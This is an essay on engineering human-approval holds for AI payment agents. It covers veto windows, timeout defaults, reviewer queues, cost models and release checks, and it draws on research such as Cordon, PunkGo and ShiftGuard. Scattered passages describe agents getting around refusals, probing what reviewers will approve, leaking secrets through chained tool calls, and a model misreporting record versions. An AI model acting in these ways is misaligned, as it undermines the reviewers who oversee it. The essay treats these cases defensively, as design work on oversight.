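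Many services don't accept idempotency keys. Among the tools tested in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), only two of the 11 write operations that could cause duplicates accepted one. Ordinary networking software makes the problem worse when it automatically retries failed requests, because neither the agent nor the reviewer sees the retry. The proxy should turn off automatic retries for any action that lacks a key.

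Asking the service whether the action went through helps only if the answer is up to date. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* found that a status check that missed recent or unfinished actions was worse than no check, because agents relied on it instead of asking for help. So when the bank's reply is lost and the bank accepts no key, the proxy should leave the payment in the Unknown state until an employee finds out what happened.

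EffectMatch takes the same cautious approach. It marks an approval as used before it sends anything, so a crash can't make the approval valid again. When the researchers removed this limit and replayed an approved request, they got a duplicate effect in all 20 runs. However, the caution can also hold up work after a step has succeeded. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped the process after it had saved the correct result but before it had recorded that it was finished. EffectMatch blocked all later steps in every run, and someone would have had to sort out each case.

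### Cordon: judging the whole task

Waghmare and Sufi's session guard catches some of the harm that builds up over several calls, because it keeps a record of what the agent has read. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds back all of a task's lasting effects until it can evaluate them together.

In one example, an agent investigates a service outage. It reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a chat message for the engineers on call. Each step is routine, but the summary may carry the key into the chat.

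Cordon treats the task as a single transaction and intercepts every tool call that has side effects. It writes file changes to a shadow copy, which the agent then reads as though it were the real file. When the agent tries to send something out, Cordon puts the action in an outbox. Each outbox entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results it came from, an idempotency key, whether anyone has authorised the action and whether Cordon has released it.

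The record of earlier results lets Cordon trace the chat message back to the logs even if the agent has reworded everything in between. Before releasing anything, Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and the links between them against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and sends the approved messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages. Each human approval covers only one action, one destination and one period of time.

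Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. With no protection, all 45 effects occurred. Defences modelled on existing ones, including prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a routine-looking helper command added data to a file that controls remote logins. A defence that checked only the request treated the command as ordinary, but Cordon detected the pending change to the file.

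The result is strong evidence that judging a whole task can reveal harm that separate checks miss. It is weaker evidence of how often Cordon would catch unfamiliar problems, because the researchers built the workflows around five kinds of risk that such a system should detect. Cordon did not reduce the success rate on harmless tasks in subsets of two standard tests. On one, the rate was 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and on the other it was 100% either way.

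In the most favourable timings, which exclude the wait for approval, tasks took 24.6–27.9% less time with Cordon than without it, largely because Cordon cut some harmful runs short. When Chen and colleagues counted the wait and approved every request, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, an increase of 22.7%. These figures imply that each approval took only about 12 seconds. An employee who has to phone a supplier will need much longer, so neither percentage predicts how a real review would affect the company's work.

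Cordon's approach would let the company's reviewer see a payment, its ledger entry and the notice to the supplier as one package. In the running example, it might still miss the most important link, between the payment and the suspicious email that supplied the new account number. Cordon starts a new transaction for each task, and the agent changed the bank details a week before it requested the payment. The payment's transaction would include the email only if the supplier file recorded where the new account number came from.

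### "Right to History": a hold with a price

Cordon offers little detail on what an agent should lose when its request is refused, or on what happens between an approval and the action. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) covers both. (This Zhang did not work on EffectMatch.) Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete, tamper-evident record of what agents do on their computers, and presents PunkGo, a program that keeps such a record and can also put requests on hold.

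In PunkGo, a person gives an agent a temporary authorisation that lists what it may change and sets a budget in units called energy. The authorisation can also list kinds of action that need a person's approval. When the agent requests one of these actions, PunkGo calculates how much energy it will use, reserves that amount from the budget, logs the request and tells the agent that the action is on hold. It does all this in one database transaction, so a crash can't leave a reservation without a matching request. If the person sets a time limit and doesn't answer before it ends, PunkGo treats the request as rejected.

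After an approval, PunkGo submits the original request again and repeats every check, skipping only the hold rule and the second reservation. The repeated checks would catch cases where someone had deactivated the agent or withdrawn one of its permissions during the wait. They cover only the agent's authority, so they would not detect that a colleague had already paid the invoice by hand.

When a person refuses a request, PunkGo charges the agent 20% of the reserved amount, rounded up. In Zhang's test, an agent with a budget of 1,000 units made a request that reserved 15. After the rejection, PunkGo charged three units and returned 12. Zhang argues that free refusals would let an agent keep testing what it can get approved, while charging the full amount would penalise agents that ask permission properly. The rate reflects the share of computing work PunkGo has done by the time a person decides,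 which Zhang estimates at roughly 15–25%.

This deduction does not account for the reviewer's time, which is usually the scarcer resource. At three units per refusal, the agent in the test could make more than 300 refused requests one after another before its budget ran out. The reservation limits the queue more tightly, because each waiting request ties up 15 units and the agent could have at most 66 waiting at once. A company that wants to protect its reviewers could limit the number of open holds per agent. It should also be cautious about deducting units for timeouts, since PunkGo deducts as much when the reviewer was merely absent as when the reviewer refused.

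In eight trials, PunkGo took a total of about three milliseconds to place a request on hold and process the approval, not counting the time a person needs to decide. Its main limitation as a model for a payment proxy is that it records actions but doesn't carry them out. The agent runs commands outside PunkGo and then submits the results, and PunkGo doesn't check whether the agent's reports are true. To stop a payment, the company would have to combine PunkGo's hold with a proxy that has sole control of the bank credentials.

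### Letting the agent carry on

Common programming interfaces for language models require a response to every tool call before the conversation can continue, so the agent's software must return some response before the agent can move on to other work during a hold. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a solution for slow tools that also suits a hold. The software immediately returns an interim response with a job number, then delivers the result in a separate message with the same number when the job finishes.

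For a held payment, the interim response should state plainly that no money has moved. A reply such as "request accepted" might lead the agent to tell the supplier that the payment is on its way. Pan and Hou's system returns an approval number and an estimated waiting time, and the agent can work on other tasks until a notification arrives with the decision. *AsyncTool* (2026) provides a benchmark for how well agents use such waiting time, with simulated delays and several tasks at once.

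The agent can safely continue with anything that doesn't depend on the held action. In the running example, it can process the day's other 39 payments, but it must not mark the €18,000 invoice as paid or send the supplier a payment notice. The proxy should enforce this by recording which actions depend on the payment and releasing them only after the payment reaches the Executed state. EffectMatch uses a similar rule. Zhang and colleagues tested it in 80 cases with different patterns of dependence between steps. When a step failed partway through, EffectMatch kept the steps that had already succeeded and blocked the failed step and everything that depended on it.

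The agent could also enter the payment in Cordon's shadow copy of the ledger and prepare the month's accounts on the assumption that the payment will go out. If the reviewer cancels the payment, Cordon discards both the entry and the accounts. This works only for changes that Cordon can discard, so any message based on those accounts would have to wait in the outbox.

Payments can also depend on one another because they draw on the same balance. If the account contains €20,000 and the agent schedules €5,000 of other payments during the hold, the €18,000 payment will fail or overdraw the account when a reviewer approves it at 13:30. The proxy can avoid this by subtracting held payments from the balance it reports to the agent, much as PunkGo reserves energy for waiting requests.

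When the reviewer cancels, the agent should receive the reason as well as the decision, as it does in Pan and Hou's system. An agent that learns only that the payment failed may assume a technical fault and request the payment again. If it learns that the supplier denied changing banks, it can restore the old account number, with the same approval as any other change of bank details, and then request payment to that account.

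## Choosing the length of the delay and what silence means

The proxy held the payment to the changed account from 10:00 to 14:00, but four hours was an arbitrary choice. A longer hold gives people more time to review a payment but delays every legitimate one. If nobody has reviewed the payment when the hold ends, the proxy still has to do something with it.

### What an hour of waiting buys

The model below is the author's illustration, not a published result, and most of its inputs are invented. It covers a veto window that every payment serves in full. The expected cost per payment of a hold lasting T hours is:

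C(T) = pL(1 − dF(T)) + (1 − p)cT

Here p is the chance that the payment is bad, and L is the loss if a bad payment goes out. F(T) is the chance that a reviewer has looked at the announcement by time T, and d is the catch rate, the share of bad payments that a reviewer stops after looking. Each hour of waiting costs c if the payment is good. The first half of the formula is the expected loss from bad payments that get through, and the second half is the cost of delaying good ones.

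Suppose the chance that someone looks in the next minute stays the same however long the announcement has been waiting. Then F(T) = 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ (the Greek letter tau) is the average time until someone looks. Holding payments for longer costs (1 − p)c per extra hour. It prevents losses at a rate of (pLd/τ)e^(−T/τ) per hour, which falls over time because someone has probably looked already. The hold should end when the two rates are equal:

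best T = τ ln[pLd / ((1 − p)cτ)]

If the result is negative, the best delay is zero.

Suppose p = 0.2%, L = $50,000, c = $5 an hour and τ = 1 hour. Interest on $50,000 at 8% a year is only about 46 cents an hour, so the rest of the $5 allows for staff time and annoyed suppliers. With no hold, the expected loss is $100 per payment. If reviewers stop half of the bad payments they see, the hold initially prevents $50 of expected losses an hour. The best delay is 2.3 hours, when that rate has fallen to $5 an hour, the cost of waiting. This delay cuts the expected cost per payment to about $66, including the cost of waiting.

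| Inputs | Best delay | Cost with no delay | Cost with best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above, d = 0.5 | 2.3 hours | $100 | $66 |
| Catch rate of 13.6% | 1.0 hour | $100 | $96 |
| Loss of $500 | None | $1 | $1 |
| Reviewers look after 5 minutes on average | 24 minutes | $100 | $52 |
| Reviewers look after 3 hours on average | 3.6 hours | $100 | $83 |
| Reviewers look after 12 hours on average | None | $100 | $100 |
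| 2% of payments are bad | 4.6 hours | $1,000 | $528 |

The catch rate matters most. At 13.6%, one of the measured rates discussed below, the best hold saves less than $4 per payment, and a longer hold would add to the cost. At 50%, no hold can bring the cost below $50, because reviewers miss half of the bad payments they look at.

Slower reviewers justify a longer delay only up to a point. With the other inputs unchanged, the best delay never exceeds 3.7 hours, and it drops to zero once reviewers take more than about ten hours on average to look. A company with reviewers that slow needs a better way of reaching them, because a longer delay won't help.

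The formula also gives the smallest potential loss that makes a payment worth holding. It is about $5,000 when d = 0.5 and about $18,000 when d = 0.136. Neither figure includes the reviewer's time, which would raise both.

### How soon reviewers look

How quickly a reviewer responds depends heavily on how the announcement arrives. Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California, gave each member of a research group a software agent that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered people for presentations. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) report in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that users took five minutes on average to answer when the agent opened a dialog box on their workstation, and an hour when it contacted them on a handheld device. They took about two days to decide whether to give a talk. In the model, cutting the response time from one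 hour to five minutes saves another $14 per payment and shortens the hold.

An average of one hour fits the typical email reply quite well. In *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015) studied two million Yahoo Mail users and found that half of all replies came within 47 minutes. The model's curve with τ = 1 hour has a midpoint of 42 minutes. But the mean reply time in the study was 1,157 minutes, over 19 hours, because a small share of replies came extremely late. A curve of the model's shape with a 47-minute midpoint would have a mean of only 68 minutes.

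*The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* traces such long tails to people handling their highest-priority task first, so that they answer some messages almost at once and leave others for days. The longer a reviewer has been silent, then, the less likely they are to look at the announcement of a held action in the next hour. Extending a hold from three hours to six therefore helps less than the formula suggests, and giving the announcement a higher priority helps more.

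Some announcements will never be opened, and the Yahoo figures can't show how many because they cover only messages that got a reply. If nobody opens 20% of the announcements, the best delay in the model falls slightly, to 2.1 hours, and the cost rises to $75.

Objections may also take longer than approvals. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes that coding agents proposed to software projects. The median time was 1.2 hours to acceptance and 24.3 hours to rejection, and 49% of acceptances but only 22% of rejections came within the first hour. Part of this gap has little to do with careful reading, since some projects automatically close inactive proposals and, with three of the six agents, the person who ran the agent usually accepted the fix too. Still, a company that sets its veto window by how fast people approve payments could close it before most objections arrive.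 If objections to payments were as slow as these rejections, τ would be about 35 hours and the formula would give a hold of zero. People should respond faster to an announcement with a deadline than to a software proposal without one, but the company would need to check this in its own records.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency, rejection rate and time to acknowledgment among the things to measure. The time to acknowledgment gives an estimate of τ. The rejection rate doesn't give d, because a rate of 1% could mean that reviewers caught every bad payment or that they missed most of them. Latency can also mislead, because an overloaded reviewer can look quick on average. Kooti and colleagues found that people who received more email answered a smaller share of it, and sometimes answered faster. The company should therefore also track the share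 of announcements that nobody opens.

A reviewer needs time to check an action after first looking at it. An article by TinyFish makes this point with a driving-simulator study of 79 people. Those who had been reading or watching video got their hands back on the wheel as quickly as those who had been watching the road, but then steered worse. In the payment example, the reviewer has to phone the supplier. If the call takes 20 minutes, the hold should be 20 minutes longer, which adds about $1.70 to the cost per payment. The screen should also have a button that pauses the timer during a check, because a reviewer who opens the announcement at 13:50 can't finish a 20-minute call by 14:00.

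### Execute, cancel or keep waiting

With τ = 1 hour, nobody has looked at about 10% of payments by the end of a 2.3-hour hold. The default on expiry determines whether the proxy then executes these payments, cancels them or leaves them waiting.

Suppose the company switches from executing on silence to cancelling on silence, and releases each payment as soon as a reviewer approves it. At 2.3 hours and d = 0.5, bad payments that a reviewer wrongly approves cost $45 per payment on average, and waiting costs about $3. The company also wrongly blocks about one good payment in ten. Cancelling on silence is cheaper than the $66 veto window if each wrongly blocked payment costs less than about $180.

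Much of that advantage comes from early release, which a veto window can also have. If both defaults allow early release, the break-even point drops to about $110, which includes about $11 for the cost of waiting under either default. The choice of default then matters only for payments that nobody has opened. Executing one has an expected loss of pL, or $100. Cancelling one has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the harm of blocking a good payment. The catch rate and the reviewers' speed don't affect this comparison, because no reviewer was involved.

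On these figures, a $500 payment to a familiar supplier should go through if the reviewer doesn't respond, because the expected loss is $1. A $50,000 payment with a 2% chance of being bad has an expected loss of $1,000, so it should not go through without a response unless blocking it would do more harm.

Most published guidance for agents favours cancelling the action when no one responds. Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for its policy toolkit, sets the default to deny and argues that an unimportant action would never have gone to a person. Arcjet's *How to Add Human Review and Approval Gates to AI Agent Actions* recommends rejection for anything irreversible. It accepts approval on expiry in occasional cases where the stakes are low and not acting would do more harm than acting, provided that someone chose this deliberately and recorded the choice in the code. *SARC* (2026),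 a design for systems that enforce rules on agents, goes further by requiring every referral to a person to state how long the action stays reversible. The system denies the action if the queue can't deliver an answer in time.

Microsoft's argument is sound for an approval gate, where a company has already decided that a person must agree. It is weaker for a veto window, which is meant for the middle group of actions that deserve a chance of review but not a guaranteed one. Cancelling when no one responds also blocks many good actions if the timeout is short. Example timeouts in developers' documentation range from five minutes at Microsoft and Temporal to seven days at Cloudflare. If reviewers take an hour on average, a five-minute timeout that ends in cancellation blocks 92% of good payments. Staff who have to restart that many will want a way around the gate. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*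 (Joshi, 2026) reports one case in which harmless approval requests pushed people toward a more permissive setting.

The argument for executing the action when the reviewer doesn't reply is that the company's work shouldn't stop because one person is away. In the first version of Electric Elves, an agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while other people sat in a meeting room. The researchers then let agents act by themselves after five minutes without a reply. When the time ran out, one agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

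Those agents had to guess what their users wanted, whereas a proxy carries out a request that it has already announced. The danger is similar, though, because both treat a missing answer as permission. This also gives a thief a reason to prevent an answer, for example by sending the fraudulent invoice during a holiday or by burying its announcement among dozens of others. The 0.2% figure may then be far too low for the payments that nobody opens.

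Leaving the action on hold until the reviewer responds avoids deciding for them. Joshi, who built one agent program and tested ten others by hand, could establish what five of them did with unanswered requests, and four of those five waited indefinitely. (Joshi's notes don't give versions or dates.) Waiting indefinitely is reasonable when the user is at the keyboard, but it works badly for a payment agent, whose task may stall for days while discounts lapse and the facts behind the payment change. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists a missing timeout as a common mistake. A reminder, which Joshi lists as a separate option, makes an open-ended wait more tolerable but doesn't help if the reviewer is on a plane.

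A better response to silence is usually to ask someone else. AWS recommends that a timeout pass the request to a second reviewer or trigger a safe default, which is typically to block the operation, according to its technical guidance. In the model, giving an equally quick deputy another 2.3 hours would reduce the share of unopened payments from 10% to 1%. Only the payments that the first reviewer missed would wait longer. The gain is smaller if both people are away for the same holiday.

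The company has to limit such extensions. An Electric Elves agent once postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because each delay was correct under its rule and nothing counted the total. Scerri and colleagues show mathematically that extra time is most useful when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. An extension doesn't help if the person is on leave or about to answer anyway. One extension to a deputy, followed by a final default, is a sensible limit.

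Whatever the default, the agent should be told when nobody answered. Joshi notes that an agent may work around a refusal if it isn't told who refused or that nobody was there. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after the proxy has cancelled the payment should see a button that starts a new request, because a wrong cancellation does less harm when the payment is easy to restart.

### Releasing a payment early

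Under the basic model, a good payment waits 2.3 hours even if a reviewer approves it after ten minutes. If the proxy releases it on approval instead, the cost of the veto window falls from $66 to about $59.

Early release also changes the best length of the hold, because an extra hour then delays only payments that nobody has checked yet. If each further hour costs the same and the chance that someone checks the payment in that hour stays constant, a hold worth starting is always worth continuing, because the situation after five hours of silence is the same as at the start. Scerri and colleagues derive this result for agents that hand a decision to a person. In the payment model, the best hold therefore has no deadline, and the cost approaches $55 as the hold gets longer.

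Neither condition holds for long in an office. The longer a person stays silent, the less likely they are to look, and the cost of waiting jumps when a discount expires or a supplier stops deliveries. The same problem arose with meetings in Electric Elves, where each minute that attendees were kept waiting did more harm than the last. Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agent should eventually take back control of most decisions. A payment hold with early release should therefore have a deadline, but it can be later than 2.3 hours because most payments will go out well before then.

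The case for early release depends on how many people can cancel a payment. Suppose two people can each cancel, both look after an hour on average, and each independently catches half of the bad payments. If every payment waits the full 2.3 hours, the cost is about $42. If the first approval releases the payment, the cost rises to about $53, because one person's careless approval ends the other's chance to cancel. Releasing only after both have approved costs about $37. Microsoft's toolkit supports rules that require a set number of reviewers to agree.

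These figures leave out the second reviewer's time. They also assume that the two reviewers judge independently, which is optimistic when both read the same misleading announcement. Even so, the proxy shouldn't let one approval end a hold meant to give several people a chance to object.

### Nights and weekends

A hold that counts down outside working hours can be worse than no hold. If the agent requests a payment at 17:00 on Friday, a 2.3-hour veto window ends at 19:18, after everyone has gone home. The company bears the cost of the delay but nobody reviews the payment, so the expected cost is about $111 rather than the $100 expected without a hold.

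Counting only the hours when a reviewer is on duty would solve this, but it can make the hold too expensive. If work resumes at 9:00 on Monday, the same hold ends at 11:18. The weekend adds 64 hours, which cost about $320 at $5 an hour, far more than the $45 of losses that the review would prevent. The longer hold is worthwhile only if a weekend hour costs less than about 50 cents or if p is above roughly 1.5%. A weekend hour plausibly costs that little for an ordinary invoice, since a supplier that is also closed won't miss the money before Monday.

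The second condition matters because attackers tend to act outside business hours. Sophos' *Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026) found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, along with 79% of data theft. The report covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026). Nights and weekends make up about three quarters of the week, so many attacks would fall then by chance. If business hours are 40 hours a week, a ransomware attack was about 2.3 times as likely in any given hour outside them as in one inside. But a company makes few legitimate payments at 3:00 on a Sunday, so the share of payments that are illegitimate could be many times higher then than during the week.

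The thieves who robbed Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 exploited days off in three countries. They struck during the Bangladeshi weekend, which was followed by the American weekend and a Philippine bank holiday, according to an investigation report cited by The Daily Star. They got $81 million to the Philippines, where banks were still closed on the Monday, according to The Express Tribune's *Typos thwart $1 billion Bangladesh account hack attempt* (2016). A hold based on one country's working hours would also need to account for the receiving bank's holidays, because those determine how soon anyone there can help recover the money.

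Actions that can't wait until Monday need a reviewer on call. If there isn't one, the proxy should report this immediately. Joshi proposes that when an agent runs with nobody present, any action that would need approval be refused at once, so that the agent can choose another course while there is still time. The payment agent, for example, could schedule the request for Monday morning.

### Queues and repeated holds

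If the company makes 40 payments in an eight-hour day, five arrive each hour. If each is held for 2.3 hours, the reviewer's list has about 11 payments on it at any time. This follows from Little's law, from the study of queues: the average number of items waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays.

Doubling the delay doubles the number of payments waiting for review, but not the reviewer's hourly work, because five new payments still arrive each hour. Checking those five takes 25 minutes at five minutes each. At 15 minutes each it takes 75, so the reviewer can check only four of every five payments, whatever the delay.

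The default, meaning what happens to a payment when the reviewer doesn't respond, determines whether anyone notices that the reviewer is overloaded. Under an approval gate without a deadline, the backlog grows by one payment an hour, or 40 in a working week, and by then a new request waits ten working hours. Under a veto window, the list stays at about 11 because unchecked payments leave it when their holds expire. One payment in five now goes out unread, but the reviewer's screen looks the same as it did before the overload.

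*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a way to manage the review of AI output, caps the total review time that an institution takes on in each period. This protects reviewers from overload but doesn't by itself limit the backlog, so the wait for a decision can still grow indefinitely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an organisation whose reviewers are over capacity add latency, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Adding latency doesn't limit the backlog either. It can spread out the requests from a busy morning, but if more payments arrive every day than reviewers can handle, only fewer requests or more reviewers will help.

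A crowded queue can also lower the share of bad actions that reviewers catch. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who has less time for the rest of the queue after checking each draft, and who therefore has reason to check less carefully when under pressure. Holding more kinds of action for review can therefore reduce the protection for the kinds the company already held. Arcjet advises holding only a small set of actions, and argues that a queue nobody has time to clear is worse than having no review step, because it creates evidence of reviews that never happened.

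Delays also add up within a task. Suppose the agent has to change a supplier's bank details, pay an invoice and send a confidential statement, and each step depends on the one before. Three full holds of 2.3 hours take 6.9 hours, most of a working day. If the system cancels an action when nobody answers, and there is a 90% chance that someone looks at each step, only 73% of such tasks would get an answer at all three.

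If the steps don't depend on each other, the agent can request them together so that the holds overlap. If the steps are dependent, the reviewer can approve them all at once, provided that the announcement shows every action and the proxy releases no others. The reviewer then also sees the changed bank details and the payment on the same screen, where the connection between them is easier to notice.

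### One delay for everything, or one for each risk

*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues, 2025) reviews 90 data-analysis systems in which people and software agents work together. It distinguishes agents that act at once, after a fixed delay, after a delay calculated from some measure, or after another party has acknowledged the action. A payment proxy can use any of these options and can vary them by payment.

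A fixed delay is easy to explain. Everyone knows that a payment announced at 10:00 will leave at 12:18, and nobody has to estimate p. But it is too expensive for small payments. Holding a $500 payment for 2.3 hours costs about $12, compared with $1 without a hold. Across 39 such payments a day, the extra cost to the company is about $430.

That calculation uses the same hourly cost of delay for small and large payments. If the hourly cost is instead proportional to the amount, the formula gives 2.3 hours for both, and a fixed delay is fine. The company should work out how the cost of delay varies with payment size before it builds a scoring system.

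Risk scores used to set the delay can be rough, because the best delay depends on the logarithm of the expected loss. When τ is one hour, a payment with ten times the expected loss needs only about 2.3 hours more, and an estimate that is off by a factor of two changes the delay by about 40 minutes. Three or four risk classes would be enough for most companies.

Risk-based delays are easier to exploit, however. If payments under $5,000 go out immediately, a thief can ask for $50,000 in 100 parts. The proxy should base the delay on the total of the payee's pending payments and those from, say, the past month. As with the announcement, it should rely on facts it can check itself, such as the age of the account number.

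### When the payment can't wait

Suppose a factory will stop unless a supplier is paid this morning, and each hour of delay costs $500. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives a delay of zero. Building a general exception for urgent payments into the proxy would still be a mistake, because a thief can easily write "urgent" in an email too.

The emergency route should make the review faster instead of removing it. If the proxy phones an on-call reviewer who responds in five minutes on average, and releases the payment on approval, the waiting costs about $42 and the review prevents $50 of expected loss. The review is then barely worthwhile, and it stops being worthwhile if the average response takes more than six minutes. But if 2% of supposedly urgent payments are bad, the review prevents $500 of expected loss and is worthwhile for an average wait of up to about an hour.

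The agent may ask for the emergency route, but a person should decide whether to use it, after confirming the deadline with someone other than the sender of the request. An emergency payment should never go out just because nobody objected, since the company has shortened the time for objections. If the on-call reviewer doesn't answer, the request should go to a deputy within minutes. Someone should review every use of the route the next day, and frequent use would suggest that the normal hold is too long.

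When a delay would do more harm than a reviewer could prevent, the company has to decide in advance what the agent may do without waiting. For example, it could let the agent immediately pay accounts it has used for a year, up to a fixed daily total. This limits the loss without requiring anyone to judge a payment in thirty seconds.

In some emergencies the agent needs to stop something quickly, and delaying its action can cause harm. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives permanently blocking a bank account as an example of an action that needs approval, and lets an organisation choose whether an unanswered request ends or stays on hold. A person can lift a temporary freeze on outgoing payments an hour later with modest disruption, so the agent could impose the freeze immediately and request approval for the permanent block. Lifting the freeze should also need approval, or a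 thief who controls the agent could undo it.

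## Checking that a held action is still right when it is released

The facts that make an action right can change while it is held. Suppose the agent requests a €900 payment to a familiar supplier at 10:00, with a two-hour veto window. A reviewer reads the announcement at 10:15 and rightly sees nothing wrong. At 11:00 the supplier phones to ask for the money, and a colleague pays the invoice by hand. At 12:00 the proxy pays it again. The hold caused the duplicate payment, because without it the ledger would have shown the invoice as paid before the supplier phoned.

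Such cases can matter even when they are rare. If one invoice in 200 (an invented figure) is paid, credited or withdrawn during its hold, a company that makes 40 payments a day will make one wrong payment a week. That is 0.5% of payments, while the model of the hold's cost assumed that 0.2% were bad from the start. Most of these errors cost less than fraud, because a familiar supplier will usually return €900. Even so, a hold without a release check could leave the company with more wrong payments than if it had no hold.

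Security researchers call this kind of flaw "time-of-check to time-of-use", in which a program checks a fact that then changes before the program relies on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study it in agents built on language models. Agent software often doesn't check again before acting. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found that the approval features of two agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved call without rereading the approval or any outside facts.

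### Three kinds of release check

A release check can stop an action under one of three rules:

1. Block if anything in the system has changed since the announcement.
2. Block if the record behind the action has changed. Many databases give each record a version number that rises with every edit, so the proxy only has to compare two numbers.
3. Block only if a stated safety condition is now false, such as "nobody has paid this invoice".

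| Change during the hold | Rule 1: any change | Rule 2: record's version | Rule 3: stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters an unrelated invoice | Block | Pay | Pay |
| A colleague adds a note to this invoice | Block | Block | Pay |
| A colleague pays this invoice | Block | Block | Block |

The first rule does not work for a hold that lasts hours. With 40 payments in an eight-hour day, the ledger changes at least every 12 minutes on average, so nearly every payment would fail the check. The second rule works if people rarely edit the record for unrelated reasons. The third rule blocks the fewest actions, but somebody has to write down the conditions.

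Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, explain the difference with an £80 refund that is waiting for approval under a limit of £100. If the limit drops to £90, the policy has a new version but the refund is still allowed. If it drops to £50, the refund is not allowed. Their software, ATR, responds to a change in one of four ways. It keeps the action, refreshes a detail such as the customer's display name, sends the task back for replanning, or blocks the action. In their tests, replanning after every version change stopped all the invalid actions but also threw out all 84,000 valid ones. (Those runs repeat 15 hand-written cases, so they don't indicate how often real changes are harmless.)

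### The ShiftGuard experiments

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the three rules in a test system called ShiftGuard, which covers 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone a role. The researchers ran each operation under 11 conditions: one with no change, five with a change that made the action unsafe, and five with a similar change that left it safe. In one pair, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. The harmful change marks the validation as failed, and the harmless one updates an audit counter. Both raise the record's version from 17 to 18.

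The main trials used a real PostgreSQL database and scripted actions. A second program timed its change to fall inside any gap between checking and writing. A separate checker then determined from the database's log whether each write was safe. Each rule went through 3,520 trials, 1,600 of them with harmless changes.

| Check | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
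| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Check first, write in a separate step | 45.5% | 0% |
| Any change | 0% | 100% |
| Record's version | 0% | 80% |
| Stated condition | 0% | 0% |

The 45.5% is the share of trials that the researchers had made unsafe (five of the 11 conditions). Writing without a check let all of them through, but the figure doesn't estimate how often an unchecked action would go wrong in practice. The 80% also depends on the mix of trials. In the remaining harmless cases, only monitoring data changed, so the record kept its version number.

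A separate check did no better than none because the test always made the change between the check and the write. The three rules avoided this by checking and writing in a single database command. A proxy can't do that with a bank, but the forced timing exaggerates the usual problem. When other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with the separate check resulted in unsafe writes, while the rate without a check reached 66% in one busy setting. Checking a payment immediately before sending it therefore removes most of the danger, since it shortens the gap from several hours to a fraction of a second.

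The stricter rules also safely completed far fewer attempts in the random-timing tests. With 16 programs making changes, 70% of them harmless, the stated-condition rule safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version rule 33.5%, and the any-change rule 3.5%.

Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small language models. Unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions when the version check used the number the model had written in its request, and in none when it used the number the software had recorded when it served the data. In 43.7% of its proposals, one model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version. A payment proxy should therefore log for itself which version of each record it used for the announcement.

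These results are good evidence about the checks but weak evidence about payments. The three models were small open ones, although two larger open models gave similar results in a simulator. The researchers scripted the changes and chose how many would be harmless. In the random-timing tests, the agents paused for at most 0.3 seconds, far less than a four-hour hold. More will change in four hours, including things nobody thought to write a condition for.

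### What a stated condition can miss

Zheng and colleagues tested that last problem with five hazards outside the stated conditions. The third rule let all five through in every trial. In one, the approval for granting a role expired before the agent granted it. In another, a file gained a new user just before the agent deleted it. The two stricter rules caught three hazards, because those hazards changed the record itself, but missed the two where the relevant fact was in a different table.

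The third rule is therefore more convenient than the second but gives less protection against surprises. A company can combine them by sorting the fields of each record into three groups: those that a condition tests, those known to be harmless, and all others. A change to a field in the last group sends the payment back to the reviewer. Similarly, when ATR can't tell whether a changed input matters, it either replans or blocks.

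Facts in other tables take more work to check. For the file deletion, the researchers added a test for new users of the file. The test worked when the new user was already in the database, but failed in all 100 trials in which another program was still saving that user. The errors stopped only when both programs had to lock the same record before acting, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

The payment company can use a simple version of this lock. At 10:00 the proxy marks the invoice "payment on hold", and anyone who wants to pay it by hand has to clear the mark first, which cancels the held payment. The colleague who took the supplier's call at 11:00 would then have seen the mark. The lock works only if every way of paying an invoice checks for the mark.

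Some conditions depend on what other people are doing. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) contrasts a cap on each transfer, which software can check from the request alone, with a shared budget that other transfers may have used up, so the proxy has to read the budget again at release. Lyu and colleagues changed a refund policy after the initial check but before the refund. A final check of only the order's version let the refund through in all 100 runs, while a check that also covered the policy's version stopped it every time.

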